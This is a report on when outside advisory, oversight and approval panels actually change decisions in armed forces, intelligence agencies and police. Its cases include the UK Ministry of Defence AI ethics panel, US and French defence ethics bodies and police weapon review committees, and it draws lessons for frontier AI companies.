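# When Advisory Panels Change Decisions in Security Organisations, and What Frontier AI Companies Can Learn

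## What these panels are and how to tell whether one changed a decision

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police forces often ask groups of outsiders to advise on their work or check it, and legislatures sometimes impose such groups on them. The members may be retired officers, judges, academics, engineers or ordinary citizens. Companies that sell to armies and police forces have set up similar groups, and so have frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these panels stopped or changed a programme, while others mainly lent respectability to decisions already made. It can be hard to tell the two kinds apart from the outside.

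In this report, a security organisation is any body whose work rests on force or secrecy, including the companies that supply such bodies. The panels around these organisations differ most in what happens when the organisation disagrees with them. An advisory panel gives advice that the organisation is free to reject. For example, the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services advised the US defence secretary on the recruitment and treatment of military women. An oversight body examines and reports on an organisation's past or current activities, usually under a law, as the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board does for federal counterterrorism programmes. An approval body must consent before an activity can start or continue. In Britain, for example, a judicial commissioner must approve most interception warrants before an intelligence agency can act on them.

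A body's title doesn't show which of the three kinds it is, since a "board" or a "commission" can be any of them. A few bodies fit none of the three well, such as the American commissions that draw up lists of military bases to close. The president and Congress must accept or reject such a list without revising it, so these commissions do more than advise but have less power than a body with a veto, which can stop a decision outright. *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama's study of American national security commissions, leaves them out.

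A security organisation can ignore its advisers more easily than an ordinary government department can, and with less risk that anyone will notice. A health ministry's advisers can read the same journals and hospital statistics as the ministry, but an intelligence agency's advisers know about a programme only what the agency or the law allows them to see. Advice can also easily arrive after the decision, because operations run over hours or days while most panels meet a few times a year.

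In a hierarchy, a junior officer who shares a panel's doubts suffers for saying so in front of outsiders, but once a minister or commander takes the panel's side, the chain of command can push a change through quickly. The hardest problem may be that few people can check a claim. If a transport ministry misrepresents its advisers, rival experts will object. But few people outside an air force can say whether a targeting system performs as described, and many of those people have worked for the air force or its contractors. Frontier labs have no military chain of command, but they have trade secrets and tight release schedules, and few outsiders can test a model thoroughly without the company's help.

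### Why organisations want experts

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) gives three reasons why a bureaucracy might want expert advice. The obvious one is to make better decisions, which Boswell calls the instrumental use. For example, an army losing vehicles to roadside bombs asks engineers how to armour them and follows their advice. An organisation may also want authority, which Boswell calls the legitimising use. Visibly consulting respected people shows that it takes evidence seriously, which helps it keep its budget and remit more or less regardless of what the experts say. The third reason, the substantiating use, is to get backing for a side the organisation has already picked in a dispute, as when an air force set on buying a drone looks for a study that favours drones.

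The usual complaint about panels is narrower than any of these. It is that organisations use them for legitimation, which in this critical sense means making a decision look acceptable without letting the panel affect it. An organisation that sets up a panel to gain authority or backing can end up doing this, but it does not have to, because members recruited for show may turn out to be persuasive.

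Boswell also tried to predict which organisations use advice to improve their work and which use it mainly for show. She borrows a distinction from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson between bodies that answer for their results and bodies that answer mainly for their statements and decisions. The first kind should want advice that improves results, while the second should care more about having advisers to point to. On that reasoning, an army at war should make very good use of experts, because it soon learns whether their advice was good and suffers if it wasn't. An intelligence agency in peacetime should be more tempted to keep advisers for show, because most of its results are secret and outsiders have little to judge it by except its words and procedures. Both examples extrapolate from Boswell's theory, since she did not study security organisations.

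She argues that advice is useful for supporting one side of a policy dispute only if people disagree about the policy and accept that evidence can settle the disagreement. When the dispute is about values and popular support decides it, a technical study does little to help either side. Disputes over autonomous weapons involve both technical questions and values. Engineers can assess whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a farmer, but not whether a machine should make that choice at all.

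Each use ought to leave different traces. Officials who want advice in order to decide will choose topics that match upcoming decisions, the decision-makers will read the results, and nobody will care much whether the public hears about it. If officials want authority, the topics will fit the organisation's work only loosely, the decision-makers will have little contact with the experts, and the organisation will advertise the arrangement widely. Officials who want backing in a dispute will choose topics that bear on it, take more interest in the conclusions than the methods, and publicise selectively. A lack of publicity is weaker evidence in a secret organisation, which may keep quiet about good and useless advice alike, but a panel that gets a lot of publicity and has no contact with the people running the programme should still arouse suspicion.

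Boswell looked for these signs in the European Migration Network, which a directorate of the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research, with the stated aim of improving immigration policy. She drew on nine interviews, questionnaires from ten officials, three of the network's meetings and its documents. But the network published a study of asylum reception systems in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Apart from the handful who ran the network, few of the directorate's staff knew of its studies.

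The officials disagreed about how the network was useful. Those who coordinated it maintained that it fed into policy. Senior officials valued it because a study of, for example, migrants in the health sector might get national governments used to discussing a subject they preferred to avoid. Its purpose also changed. The Commission had first wanted independent, well-reputed researchers for their scientific standing, but national interior ministries wanted to choose the members and mostly chose officials. By 2004 or 2005 the Commission was talking about support for decisions, and had noticed that governments might be more willing to endorse findings their own people had helped produce.

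Boswell picked this single case because symbolic uses were likely in an insecure directorate working in a bitterly contested field. She fairly calls it a "plausibility probe", since it can't show how common such uses are. It does explain how one panel can serve all three uses, because people in an organisation want different things from the same advice and change their minds. In *The Return of the Expert*, Boswell (2020) described a government using scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic to get decisions right, to show the public that it had evidence, and to be able to blame the science if the policy failed. A defence minister could easily use an ethics panel in the same ways.

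### A test for influence

It follows that the reason for creating a panel settles very little. The thing to look for is counterfactual influence: the difference between what an organisation decided and what it would have decided without the panel. Nobody can observe the decision that never happened. Four steps narrow it down:

1. Find out what the organisation planned before the advice.
2. Establish what the panel actually said.
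3. Establish what the organisation then did.
4. Ask what else was pushing the same way.

Skipping the first step gives a panel credit for merely predicting the decision. The wording of the advice matters because a recommendation to "ensure appropriate safeguards" fits almost any later event. For the third step, an acceptance letter is weak evidence, and a cancelled contract or a rewritten rule is much better. Most claims of influence are hard to support at the fourth step, because organisations rarely change course for one reason. A court case, a scandal, an election or a budget cut may have been enough by itself.

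Tama's account of the Robb–Silberman commission has material for all four steps. In January 2004 David Kay, who led the American team searching Iraq for weapons of mass destruction, told Congress he had found no evidence of any. President George W. Bush created the commission within days, mainly to relieve the political pressure. Its mandate, the written statement of what a panel may examine, left out how the White House had handled the intelligence. Expectations were low, and when the report came out in March 2005, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that the commission could have saved everyone time by not publishing it.

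The report contained 74 proposals. One was that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) should combine its separate divisions for fighting terrorism, catching spies and handling intelligence in one service, whose budget the new director of national intelligence would control. Another was to put several parts of the Justice Department under a new assistant attorney general for national security. According to Tama, the White House had not considered overhauls on that scale before the report. Bush endorsed both ideas, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met repeatedly with agency heads to press them on the proposals they resisted. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch and the Justice Department a national security division.

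The scandal and the recent creation of the post of director of national intelligence both added to the pressure for some kind of reform. But the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed the change to his bureau, and Justice Department officials were divided over the change to theirs. One of those officials told Tama that the changes "wouldn't have happened but for the commission."

Evidence of influence is rarely much stronger than this, but it still has weaknesses. The claim about what the White House had been planning rests on a 2009 interview with one senior official, four years after the report, and officials' memories of why they did something are not the most reliable source. Mueller's opposition is stronger evidence. When an agency resists a change and then makes it, someone has pushed it to, and interviewees on both sides of the argument said Bush did so because of the commission's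 report. Tama grants that the scandal was necessary to create the demand for reform, but the commission decided what the reform would look like.

Bush also got what he had wanted. The commission could not change how the White House itself used intelligence, because its mandate excluded the subject. Critics who called the commission a device for shifting blame were right about that but wrong about the FBI. Judging a panel as a whole would obscure this difference, which is a good reason to apply the test to one decision at a time.

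Tama thinks the case is typical. He examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006, and argues that commissions formed after a disaster or scandal produce more reform than commissions formed in calm times to promote a policy. He notes the irony that panels set up to deflect pressure outperform panels set up to influence policy. He thinks their power comes mostly from the political credibility of a unanimous report by prominent people from both parties, and much less from specialist knowledge. If so, the prestige that makes a panel attractive as a way to deflect pressure also gives its advice force. But many people demand change after a disaster, so the fourth step of the test is hardest in the cases where panels seem to achieve the most. Tama's statistical controls for other variables help with this problem,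 but no data set of 51 commissions can remove it completely.

### What adoption rates leave out

Panels and their defenders usually offer a simpler measure, the implementation rate, which is the share of a panel's recommendations that somebody counts the organisation as having carried out. The US privacy board has published counts of this kind, and the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services had a very high rate.

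The committee dated from 1951. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the committee's website, reported that the committee had submitted over 1,100 recommendations and that the Pentagon had fully or partially adopted about 94% of them. The Department of Defense put the figure at about 97% of more than 1,000 recommendations as of 2022. In May 2025 six members of Congress cited the 94% figure in a letter urging Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the committee, according to Navy Times' *Defense advisory boards including DACOWITS to shutter in DOD purge* (2025). Hegseth closed the committee that September.

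94% of 1,100 is more than 1,030 recommendations. It would be remarkable if an advisory panel with no power to compel anyone had changed the US armed forces' decisions that many times, and the figure does not show that it did. The committee was reporting on itself, and "fully or partially" covers both a new law and a half-finished pilot scheme. The figure also has no baseline, so a recommendation that the services were about to carry out anyway counts the same as one they had fought for years. After seven decades, the committee presumably knows what the department will accept, and may choose its requests accordingly. The committee could still have been very influential, but the 94% figure is not enough to establish that.

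Other counts of the same department use other definitions and get quite different numbers. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, tracks what happens to its own recommendations. GAO (2009) closes a recommendation as implemented if the department has carried it out in full or essentially met its intent. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2008, GAO made 3,099 recommendations to the Defense Department. By September 2009 it had closed 1,878 of them as implemented, or 61%, and 841 were still open. If the open ones are excluded, the same record gives a rate of 83% (1,878 out of 2,258).

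Later figures are similar. The department had implemented 69% of GAO's four-year-old recommendations as of November 2023, compared with a government-wide average of 75%, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Trails Fed Averages in Adopting Recommendations*. Since GAO's June 2023 report, it had completed 19 of the 89 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities. That count covers roughly one year's progress, so it isn't comparable with the 69%, but it is a reminder that an average over all recommendations is a poor guide to progress on the important ones.

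The Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, made a stricter count. According to the Association of Defense Communities, the office reviewed 18 recommendations on diversity from a commission's 2011 report and the department's own plan for 2012 to 2017. More than a decade later, the department had fully accomplished six of them. The investigators blamed missing policy, unclear responsibilities and poor data, and said the department could not determine what progress it had made. Since the department could not measure its own progress, confident percentages from anyone else deserve some scepticism.

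| Recommendations | Who counted | What counted as success | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women-in-the-services committee, since 1951 | The committee | Full or partial adoption | About 94% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Audit recommendations to the Defense Department, 2001–2008 | The auditors | Action complete, or intent essentially met | 61% of all, 83% of those closed | GAO |
| Audit recommendations to the Defense Department, after four years | The auditors | Implementation | 69% | MeriTalk |
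| Diversity recommendations of 2011–2012 | The inspector general | Full accomplishment | 6 of 18 (33%) | Association of Defense Communities |

These rows concern different recommendations, so part of the spread may be real. An auditor's request for better bookkeeping and a committee's request for better-fitting body armour differ in difficulty. But the rates fall as the counting becomes stricter and is done by people with less interest in a high number, as we would expect if the counting affected the rates a good deal.

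The inspector general's list shows another weakness, because it counts small and large changes equally. Its six accomplished items include adopting a definition of diversity, which requires a paragraph, and opening combat roles to women, which changed who could do which jobs in the armed forces. The combat item is also useful for practising the fourth step, because the women-in-the-services committee had called for the same change. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta lifted the ban on women in ground combat in January 2013. By then, two panels had recommended the change, women had come under fire during a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a lawsuit by servicewomen was before the courts. Both panels can list the decision as a success, but without the department's internal papers we can only guess how much either contributed.

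Scholars who study commissions face the same problem of what to count. Tama cites Thomas Wolanin, who followed 99 commissions and found that about half of them got an important recommendation acted on, and Amy Zegart, who found that the vast majority of proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001 led to no action. These findings are compatible because Wolanin counted commissions with at least one success and Zegart counted proposals. If a commission makes 40 proposals and gets only one important one adopted, Wolanin's method counts one successful commission, while Zegart's counts 39 failed proposals. ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that the commissions that perform best in Tama's own research, those the executive creates in a crisis and gives a narrow task, see about half of their recommendations implemented on average.

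A panel's implementation rate can greatly overstate its influence. In a made-up example, a panel gives an air force 20 recommendations about a targeting system, and the air force accepts 18, an implementation rate of 90%. But the air force's earlier planning papers show that it had planned 12 of those changes before the panel first met. Another 4 altered only wording, such as a new preamble to a manual. That leaves 2 recommendations, or 10% of the original 20, that altered the programme, perhaps by lengthening the test period and removing one feature.

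The air force can truthfully advertise that it accepted 90% of the panel's recommendations, but the 2 it rejected also matter. If one of them was to keep the system out of cities until the tests were over, the air force may have rejected the only recommendation that would have required it to give anything up.

The 10% figure may understate the panel's influence. Planned reforms are often dropped, and a panel's endorsement can keep one alive through a budget round, so the panel may have helped some of the 12 survive. Staff inside the air force may also have given the panel an idea that their superiors had not acted on. Junior staff would then be using the panel to support their side of a dispute, which is Boswell's substantiating use, and the panel would have made a difference even though the idea was not its own. The organisation's claim that it "was already doing this" also needs checking,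 preferably against a dated document, because officials who dislike appearing to yield to outside pressure have a reason to make that claim. A rate of 10% also doesn't mean the panel failed. Two changes to a targeting system could matter more than a hundred changes to a personnel manual, and a panel could raise its percentage simply by asking for easier things.

### Influence that leaves no record

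Counting accepted recommendations tends to give a panel too much credit, but it can also give too little, and this error may be just as large. Staff who expect a panel to object may drop a plan before the panel sees it, which leaves no recommendation to count and no decision for the organisation to explain.

The best evidence for this comes from the select committees of the British House of Commons, groups of members of parliament that examine the work of government departments. The Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* summarises research by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton covering 1997 to 2010, which included over 50 interviews with parliamentary and government insiders. Many committee recommendations made it into policy, but Benton called the deterrent effect the most important one. Government insiders often asked themselves how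 a step would look to a committee.

This may not apply to armies. The committees cover the whole of government, and the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* singled out the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee for a particularly unproductive relationship. Interviewees may also exaggerate, because committee staff are flattered to think that officials fear them, and officials look better if they say they had considered objections before anyone raised them.

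In the air force example, suppose that staff had shelved 3 further projects because they expected the panel to object. The panel would then have changed 5 decisions, but the strict count would still be 2 and the implementation rate would still be 90%. Only someone who saw the abandoned drafts, or talked to the people who wrote them, could know about the other 3. The record would look the same if staff had never thought of those projects.

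So a claim that staff changed a plan because they expected the panel to object needs its own evidence. A dated draft with a note giving the expected objection would be excellent evidence, and an account from a staff member who wanted the project and lost would be nearly as good. Without such evidence, it is still worth asking whether staff had reason to fear the panel. They will adjust their plans only if they think the panel will find out and that its objection will hurt them. A panel that sees finished systems at the organisation's invitation and reports in private gives them little reason to do so, and much less than one that can demand documents and publish what it finds.

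### The choice of cases

The four steps require documents, and most panels leave very few. The cases below come from the minority with a public record of at least the advice and the outcome. They cover armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and their suppliers, followed by the frontier labs. The panels are worth comparing because their powers differ: some could only write to the head of the organisation, while others could publish on their own authority or refuse consent.

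Choosing cases in this way favours panels that entered the record because a law required publication, members resigned in public, or a scandal brought in journalists. A panel that quietly talked a general out of a bad idea is likely to be missing, and so is one that met for five years and achieved nothing. The cases therefore cannot show how often panels change decisions.

They also cannot cleanly separate the effects of different powers. A legislature that lets a board see secret documents will often also let it publish reports and protect its members from dismissal. If such a board gets results, it is hard to tell which provision was responsible, and no statistical method can settle the question when there are more provisions than cases. Tama's 51 commissions allow some statistical testing, but only because he kept to a single type: temporary panels with purely advisory power, at least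 one private citizen among the members, and a final report due within four years. His sample therefore excludes standing boards and every kind of approval body, so his results apply to a lab's permanent safety committee only by analogy.

A few good cases can still show that something is possible and how it happened. One advisory panel that got a programme stopped would refute the claim that only a veto works. If a panel with wide access and the right to publish changed nothing, the details of how the organisation avoided changing are likely to help whoever designs the next panel more than an average would.

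## A mandate to advise on principles: defence AI ethics panels

The UK Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise on ethical principles for military AI and how to put them into practice. Its members were academics, engineers, a campaigner, and senior officials and officers. The panel had met at least eleven times by June 2026, when the government announced a different group. Enough of the panel's papers are public to follow much of what it did. It had very few powers, so it is a fair test of what advice alone can achieve when it concerns principles rather than particular weapons.

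### Two hours a quarter

In the panel's terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence asked for "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on the principles, policies and frameworks behind its use of AI. The panel could not make decisions and had no formal place in the ministry's governance. The permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, was to chair the panel, advise ministers on AI ethics and decide whether a conflict of interest ruled anyone out. The terms gave the other members no route of their own to ministers.

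Members would meet formally no more than once a quarter, receive their papers at least 48 hours ahead and spend about two hours a quarter in meetings. Officials took minutes but did not publish them, although anyone could request them under freedom of information law. Outside members could talk about military AI in general, but not about the panel's discussions, and they needed permission to share its papers. An outside member who wanted a colleague's opinion on a draft policy might therefore have only two days to get permission and a reply.

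The panel used only part of the time it had. It held 11 meetings from March 2021 to December 2025, whereas quarterly meetings would have made about 20. Three times, about nine months or more passed between meetings. At two hours each, the 11 meetings total 22 hours, or roughly three working days in almost five years.

The permanent secretary chaired the first meeting, a deputy chaired the third, and a director general, one rank lower still, chaired the fifth. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), by a British group that campaigns against armed drones, took this as a sign that top officials were losing interest. That judgement was a little early, because Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, was chairing the meetings by September 2023 and still did so in February 2025. Lincoln's other duties are more of a concern. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he said he was responsible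 to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy, so the person running the ethics discussion also had to get AI adopted and had an obvious reason to avoid advice that would slow adoption.

Decision-makers attended the British panel's meetings, an advantage that the European Migration Network studied by Boswell lacked. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy head of the command that held many of the key parts of the military's AI work, attended regularly. If the panel had little effect on weapons programmes, a lack of senior attention was not the reason.

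### What the panel changed

The panel's best-known product is the set of five ethical principles for military AI that the ministry published in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Officials had written a draft before the panel first met on 1 March 2021. Members discussed it that day and an updated version later that month, then sent written comments. At the third meeting, in October, officials told them how they had responded to the comments. The minutes, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), list "minor wording changes".

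Four years later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) called the panel "instrumental in the development of" the principles. The two descriptions can both be true, because the minor changes followed only the written comments, and the panel may have secured larger changes between the two March meetings. Comparing the first draft with the published text would show whether it did. The first step of the test for influence is to find out what the organisation had planned, and the available evidence shows only that officials already had a draft. Some set of principles was coming anyway, since the terms of reference had announced one and the Pentagon had adopted its own in February 2020. The panel's counterfactual influence must therefore have been on the wording, where the only dated evidence suggests a small effect.

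There are other signs of the panel's influence. In October 2021 members wanted the ministry to publish their names alongside the principles, and it did. In April 2023 Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs an analytics company, asked for principles grounded in practical examples. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that works to limit harm from weapons, felt the direction was not yet clear and suggested concrete case studies. By January 2024 officials were collecting case studies from AI project teams "as recommended by the panel", according to the minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024). This is better evidence of influence than the word "instrumental", because the request came before the action and the ministry credited it. The change, though, was in how the ministry explained its principles to its own staff.

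The most important product of the principles is JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in 2024 that sets rules for applying them across defence. The panel saw draft policy while officials were preparing it, and in April 2023 members gave their views on a draft implementation paper. The minutes of that meeting, in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), are mostly redacted. An outsider can establish that the panel commented and that a directive followed, but not whether the comments changed it.

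### What the ministry did not ask

The minutes from October 2021, January 2024, February 2025 and December 2025 contain no request for the panel's view on whether a particular weapon or targeting system should go ahead, or on what terms, and its mandate did not require one. This is the main difference between the panel and the British committee that assesses the medical risks of each less-lethal weapon.

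The panel came closest in January 2024, when it spent part of a meeting on a drone system meant to help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. The system was a proof-of-concept project by four universities with civilian research funding. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics who sat on the panel and worked on the project, presented it. Members raised sensible concerns that medics might trust the system too readily and that communications might be jammed, but the ministry was not deciding whether to buy it.

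The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record three talks to the panel in February 2025 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The discussion covered training, security and the lack of good tests for teams of people and machines, all in general terms. In December a researcher from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke about AI that helps choose targets. He argued that a false output does harm only if a person believes and acts on it, so the main safeguard is users' ability to challenge it. Members added that AI used long before a strike, for example to sort intelligence, can shape the decision without anyone noticing.

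All this applied to the ministry's "digital targeting web", which is meant to connect sensors to weapons across the armed forces at a planned cost of £1 billion. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 defence review that proposed the web, as saying that its tasks include "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". The December minutes mention the defence review several times but not the targeting web. The ministry could have shown the panel the web's design, or even a page of requirements, and asked what was missing.

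Members had seen the gap as early as October 2021, when they discussed whether an independent body could check that projects were following the principles. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics on the panel, later presented a method for an ethics board with greater decision-making powers. It would set thresholds for how far a use of AI had to satisfy each ethical requirement, depending on its risk. Officials told the January 2024 meeting that they were "considering the learnings" from her paper.

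The ministry instead built a system of internal assurance. Under JSP 936, each of 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, has named a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. Novel, riskier or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers. The principles led to a real change in who must answer for what. But the senior officers do not certify systems, each reports on their own organisation, and the power to approve stayed inside the chain of command. The ministry's October 2025 report described implementation as "at a formative stage", and the statements from all the organisations named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem.

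### How the minutes came out

On 27 April 2023, eight days after the panel's fifth meeting, Taddeo gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, told her he could find nothing about what the panel had said. He asked how the ministry chose members and whether it funded any of the academics' research. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) quotes her replies at length and notes that she received research funding from the ministry's laboratory.

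Taddeo called the panel "a good effort in the right direction". She also told the peers that the members had so far only received drafts and commented on them, and that in an hour and a half they "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. The members raised transparency at every meeting. She wanted an additional body, "a panel with a stick", that could veto or review operations. In this report's terms, that would be an approval body or an oversight body alongside the advisory panel.

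The ministry had reasons to keep some discussions private, since members and generals may speak more freely that way, and military AI involves real secrets. But the people asking for openness were the ones this privacy was supposed to help speak freely. At the April meeting Lee had argued that any annual report by the panel should include challenging voices, and that members should not have to answer for the department's actions. This suggests that at least one member had noticed the danger that the panel would lend legitimacy to those actions. The chair agreed that the panel was a "critical friend".

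In August 2023 Drone Wars UK published the papers it had obtained. In November the ministry wrote to the Lords committee that it was exploring ways to publish more. The ministry claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote in its December report that "we have not found this yet to be the case", as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). In January 2024 the ministry told the panel that it would publish minutes within about a month, and by February 2025 it was doing so routinely.

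Members had been pressing for their minutes to be published since at least October 2021, without success. The ministry gave way nine months after a parliamentary committee raised the issue in public. The members probably helped, because Taddeo's evidence gave the peers an insider's account, but she had to take the complaint to a body that could publish its findings. The later minutes still mostly list points without names, so a reader can't tell whether a remark was one person's objection or everyone's advice. The ministry also did not have to publish a reply to each point.

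### The replacement

The panel met in February 2025 and not again until 3 December. The chief scientific adviser chaired the December meeting in place of an absent colleague, and officials explained that a reorganisation had left the panel's future chair unconfirmed. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members said the ministry could give them more time by holding more meetings. The secretariat agreed to draw up a schedule.

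Six months later the UK government launched a taskforce to get AI to the armed forces faster, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Its announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational experts, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. The announcement does not say outright that the panel was closing, but Drone Wars UK reported that autumn that the new group had replaced it. By November 2026 the new group had reportedly not met.

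The order of events matters more than the change of name. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from defence leaders to all staff, set out four priorities for the taskforce, including swarms of AI-enabled drones. The last of its eleven commitments on people and culture was to develop the ministry's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". A panel could be useful at that stage, because the taskforce was choosing its first projects and the framework was open to change. If the new group includes people who have built and run such AI systems, it may understand them better than the old one did, but it cannot advise on decisions made before its first meeting.

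Outside experts were still asking for basic safeguards in October, as the United Kingdom prepared to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for mandatory testing and openness about implementation.

### The American and French panels

The US Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology executives and scholars that advises the defence secretary, worked on the same kind of question but had the large advantage that its advice was public before the Pentagon acted on it. The board, then led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, consulted for over a year and voted on its principles at an open meeting in October 2019. It proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles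 in February 2020.

Both texts are available, so readers can see what the department changed. The board's "equitable" principle called for avoiding unintended bias in combat and non-combat systems that could inadvertently harm people. The adopted version calls for the department to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and does not mention combat or harm. For "governable", the board wanted either a person or an automatic mechanism to be able to shut down a system that began to escalate a conflict. The department kept the ability to switch off a misbehaving system but dropped the reference to escalation. Still, it is hard to argue that the board had no influence, since the department adopted its five headings and much of its language.

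The principles also remained in use after a new defence secretary dismissed the board members who had written them, along with the members of many other Pentagon panels, in early 2021. In January 2023 the department revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that systems using AI be consistent with the principles. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The board did not create these reviews, which date from 2012, but its principles gave the reviewers another standard to apply. There is no well-documented case of the Pentagon cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of the principles.

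France's defence ethics committee began work in January 2020, with 18 civilian and military members under Bernard Pêcheur, a senior jurist. Its first opinion, which the armed forces ministry released that December, was on "augmented soldiers", whose abilities might be extended by drugs, implants or other techniques. The committee accepted such research but opposed changes that would, for example, undermine a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the minister, summed up her policy as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation. She also said invasive augmentation was not on the French forces' agenda. The committee had therefore set limits on programmes that France was not pursuing, which may bind a future minister but did not stop anything at the time.

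The committee's 2021 opinion on weapons rejected fully autonomous lethal systems and accepted systems with some autonomous functions under human command. Parly had already ruled out the first kind in the April 2019 speech in which she announced the committee. The committee worked out the second category and the conditions for using it, and French diplomats later used the same distinction in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The opinion thus influenced doctrine, and perhaps what engineers may propose, but no French weapons programme is publicly known to have changed course because of either of the committee's opinions.

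| Panel | Best evidence of influence | Known change to a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Small changes to the wording of the principles, and a collection of case studies | None |
| US Defense Innovation Board | Five principles adopted with edits, later part of a weapons directive | None |
| French defence ethics committee | A distinction between full and partial autonomy in weapons | None |

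### Is early advice worth having?

Defenders of such panels can fairly reply that looking at individual programmes misses the panels' influence. A principle becomes a directive, then a form that a project manager has to fill in, and years later an engineer adds a safeguard without having heard of the panel. JSP 936 shows the first half of that process. The October 2025 report says that several defence organisations updated their internal policies in response to it, and that suppliers now have a clearer idea of what the ministry requires.

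The same report praises the directive for letting teams proceed "with greater confidence". One participant at the July 2022 meeting had argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles", and in December 2025 members described ethics as an enabler. Clear rules can speed up good projects, but a rule that affects decisions must also sometimes slow or stop a project, and the ministry's report gives no example of this. Taddeo had also warned the Lords that practitioners left to apply broad principles by themselves might turn them into simple checklists, and miss cases where two principles conflict and someone has to weigh them.

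The other argument for these panels is that they can advise early, when it is much easier to change a sentence in a draft than it would be to change a system in service. An American case shows how late a safeguard can arrive. In February 2026 a US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. According to Drone Wars UK, citing a Bloomberg investigation, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven targeting system and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. After the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, added a function for re-checking the intelligence behind a target.

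The British panel had discussed closely related problems nearly three months earlier. Its members wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine, and a record of where AI had fed into a chain of smaller decisions and who had checked it. Either would have been an easy requirement to add early to the specification for the digital targeting web, and someone could have tested it later. The minutes list them as discussion points, and the only follow-up actions were to share a conference speech, plan future meetings and send in further thoughts on the policy's narrative.

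## A mandate to review each system before it is used

Police in England and Wales cannot use a new kind of stun gun, baton round or water cannon until the home secretary authorises it. Between 2002 and 2025 a small committee, later called the Scientific Advisory Committee on the Medical Implications of Less-Lethal Weapons (SACMILL), advised on the injuries each device might cause. Like the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, it could only advise. But it advised on a specific weapon shortly before someone had to decide about it, and its doubts were much harder to dismiss than the panel's.

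### How a review works

The committee grew out of the 1999 Patten report on policing in Northern Ireland, where the security forces used baton rounds. The Ministry of Defence's *Triennial Review Report* (2014) describes the committee's procedure. A review began when a board led by the Home Office, the interior ministry, asked for an opinion on a new or altered weapon. The police supplied their guidance and training papers. Home Office engineers tested how well the weapon worked, and scientists from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, assessed how it might injure people.

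A lay chair, six medical experts and two other lay members questioned the police and the scientists, then deliberated without officials in the room. They wrote a statement on the weapon's medical risks, assuming that officers followed the published guidance. The home secretary weighed the statement alongside the weapon's technical specifications and the police's need for it. The government later placed the statements in Parliament's libraries. The process cost about £52,000 a year, mostly for Dstl's support.

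West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has used a similar procedure for software. In 2019 the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee to examine the work of the force's data lab, which builds tools such as models that predict reoffending. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the main source on how the committee has worked.

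| Step | Police weapons | West Midlands data projects |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A request from the Home Office's board | The lab brings a project to a quarterly meeting |
| What the committee receives | Police guidance and training papers, and government test results | Briefing papers and a presentation by the lab |
| What the committee writes | A medical statement on one weapon | One of six set recommendations, with comments |
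| Who decides | The home secretary | The chief constable |
| What doubts can lead to | Further tests, changes to the weapon or training, or no supportive statement | Requests for information, amendments, or advice to reject |

### The water cannon London bought too early

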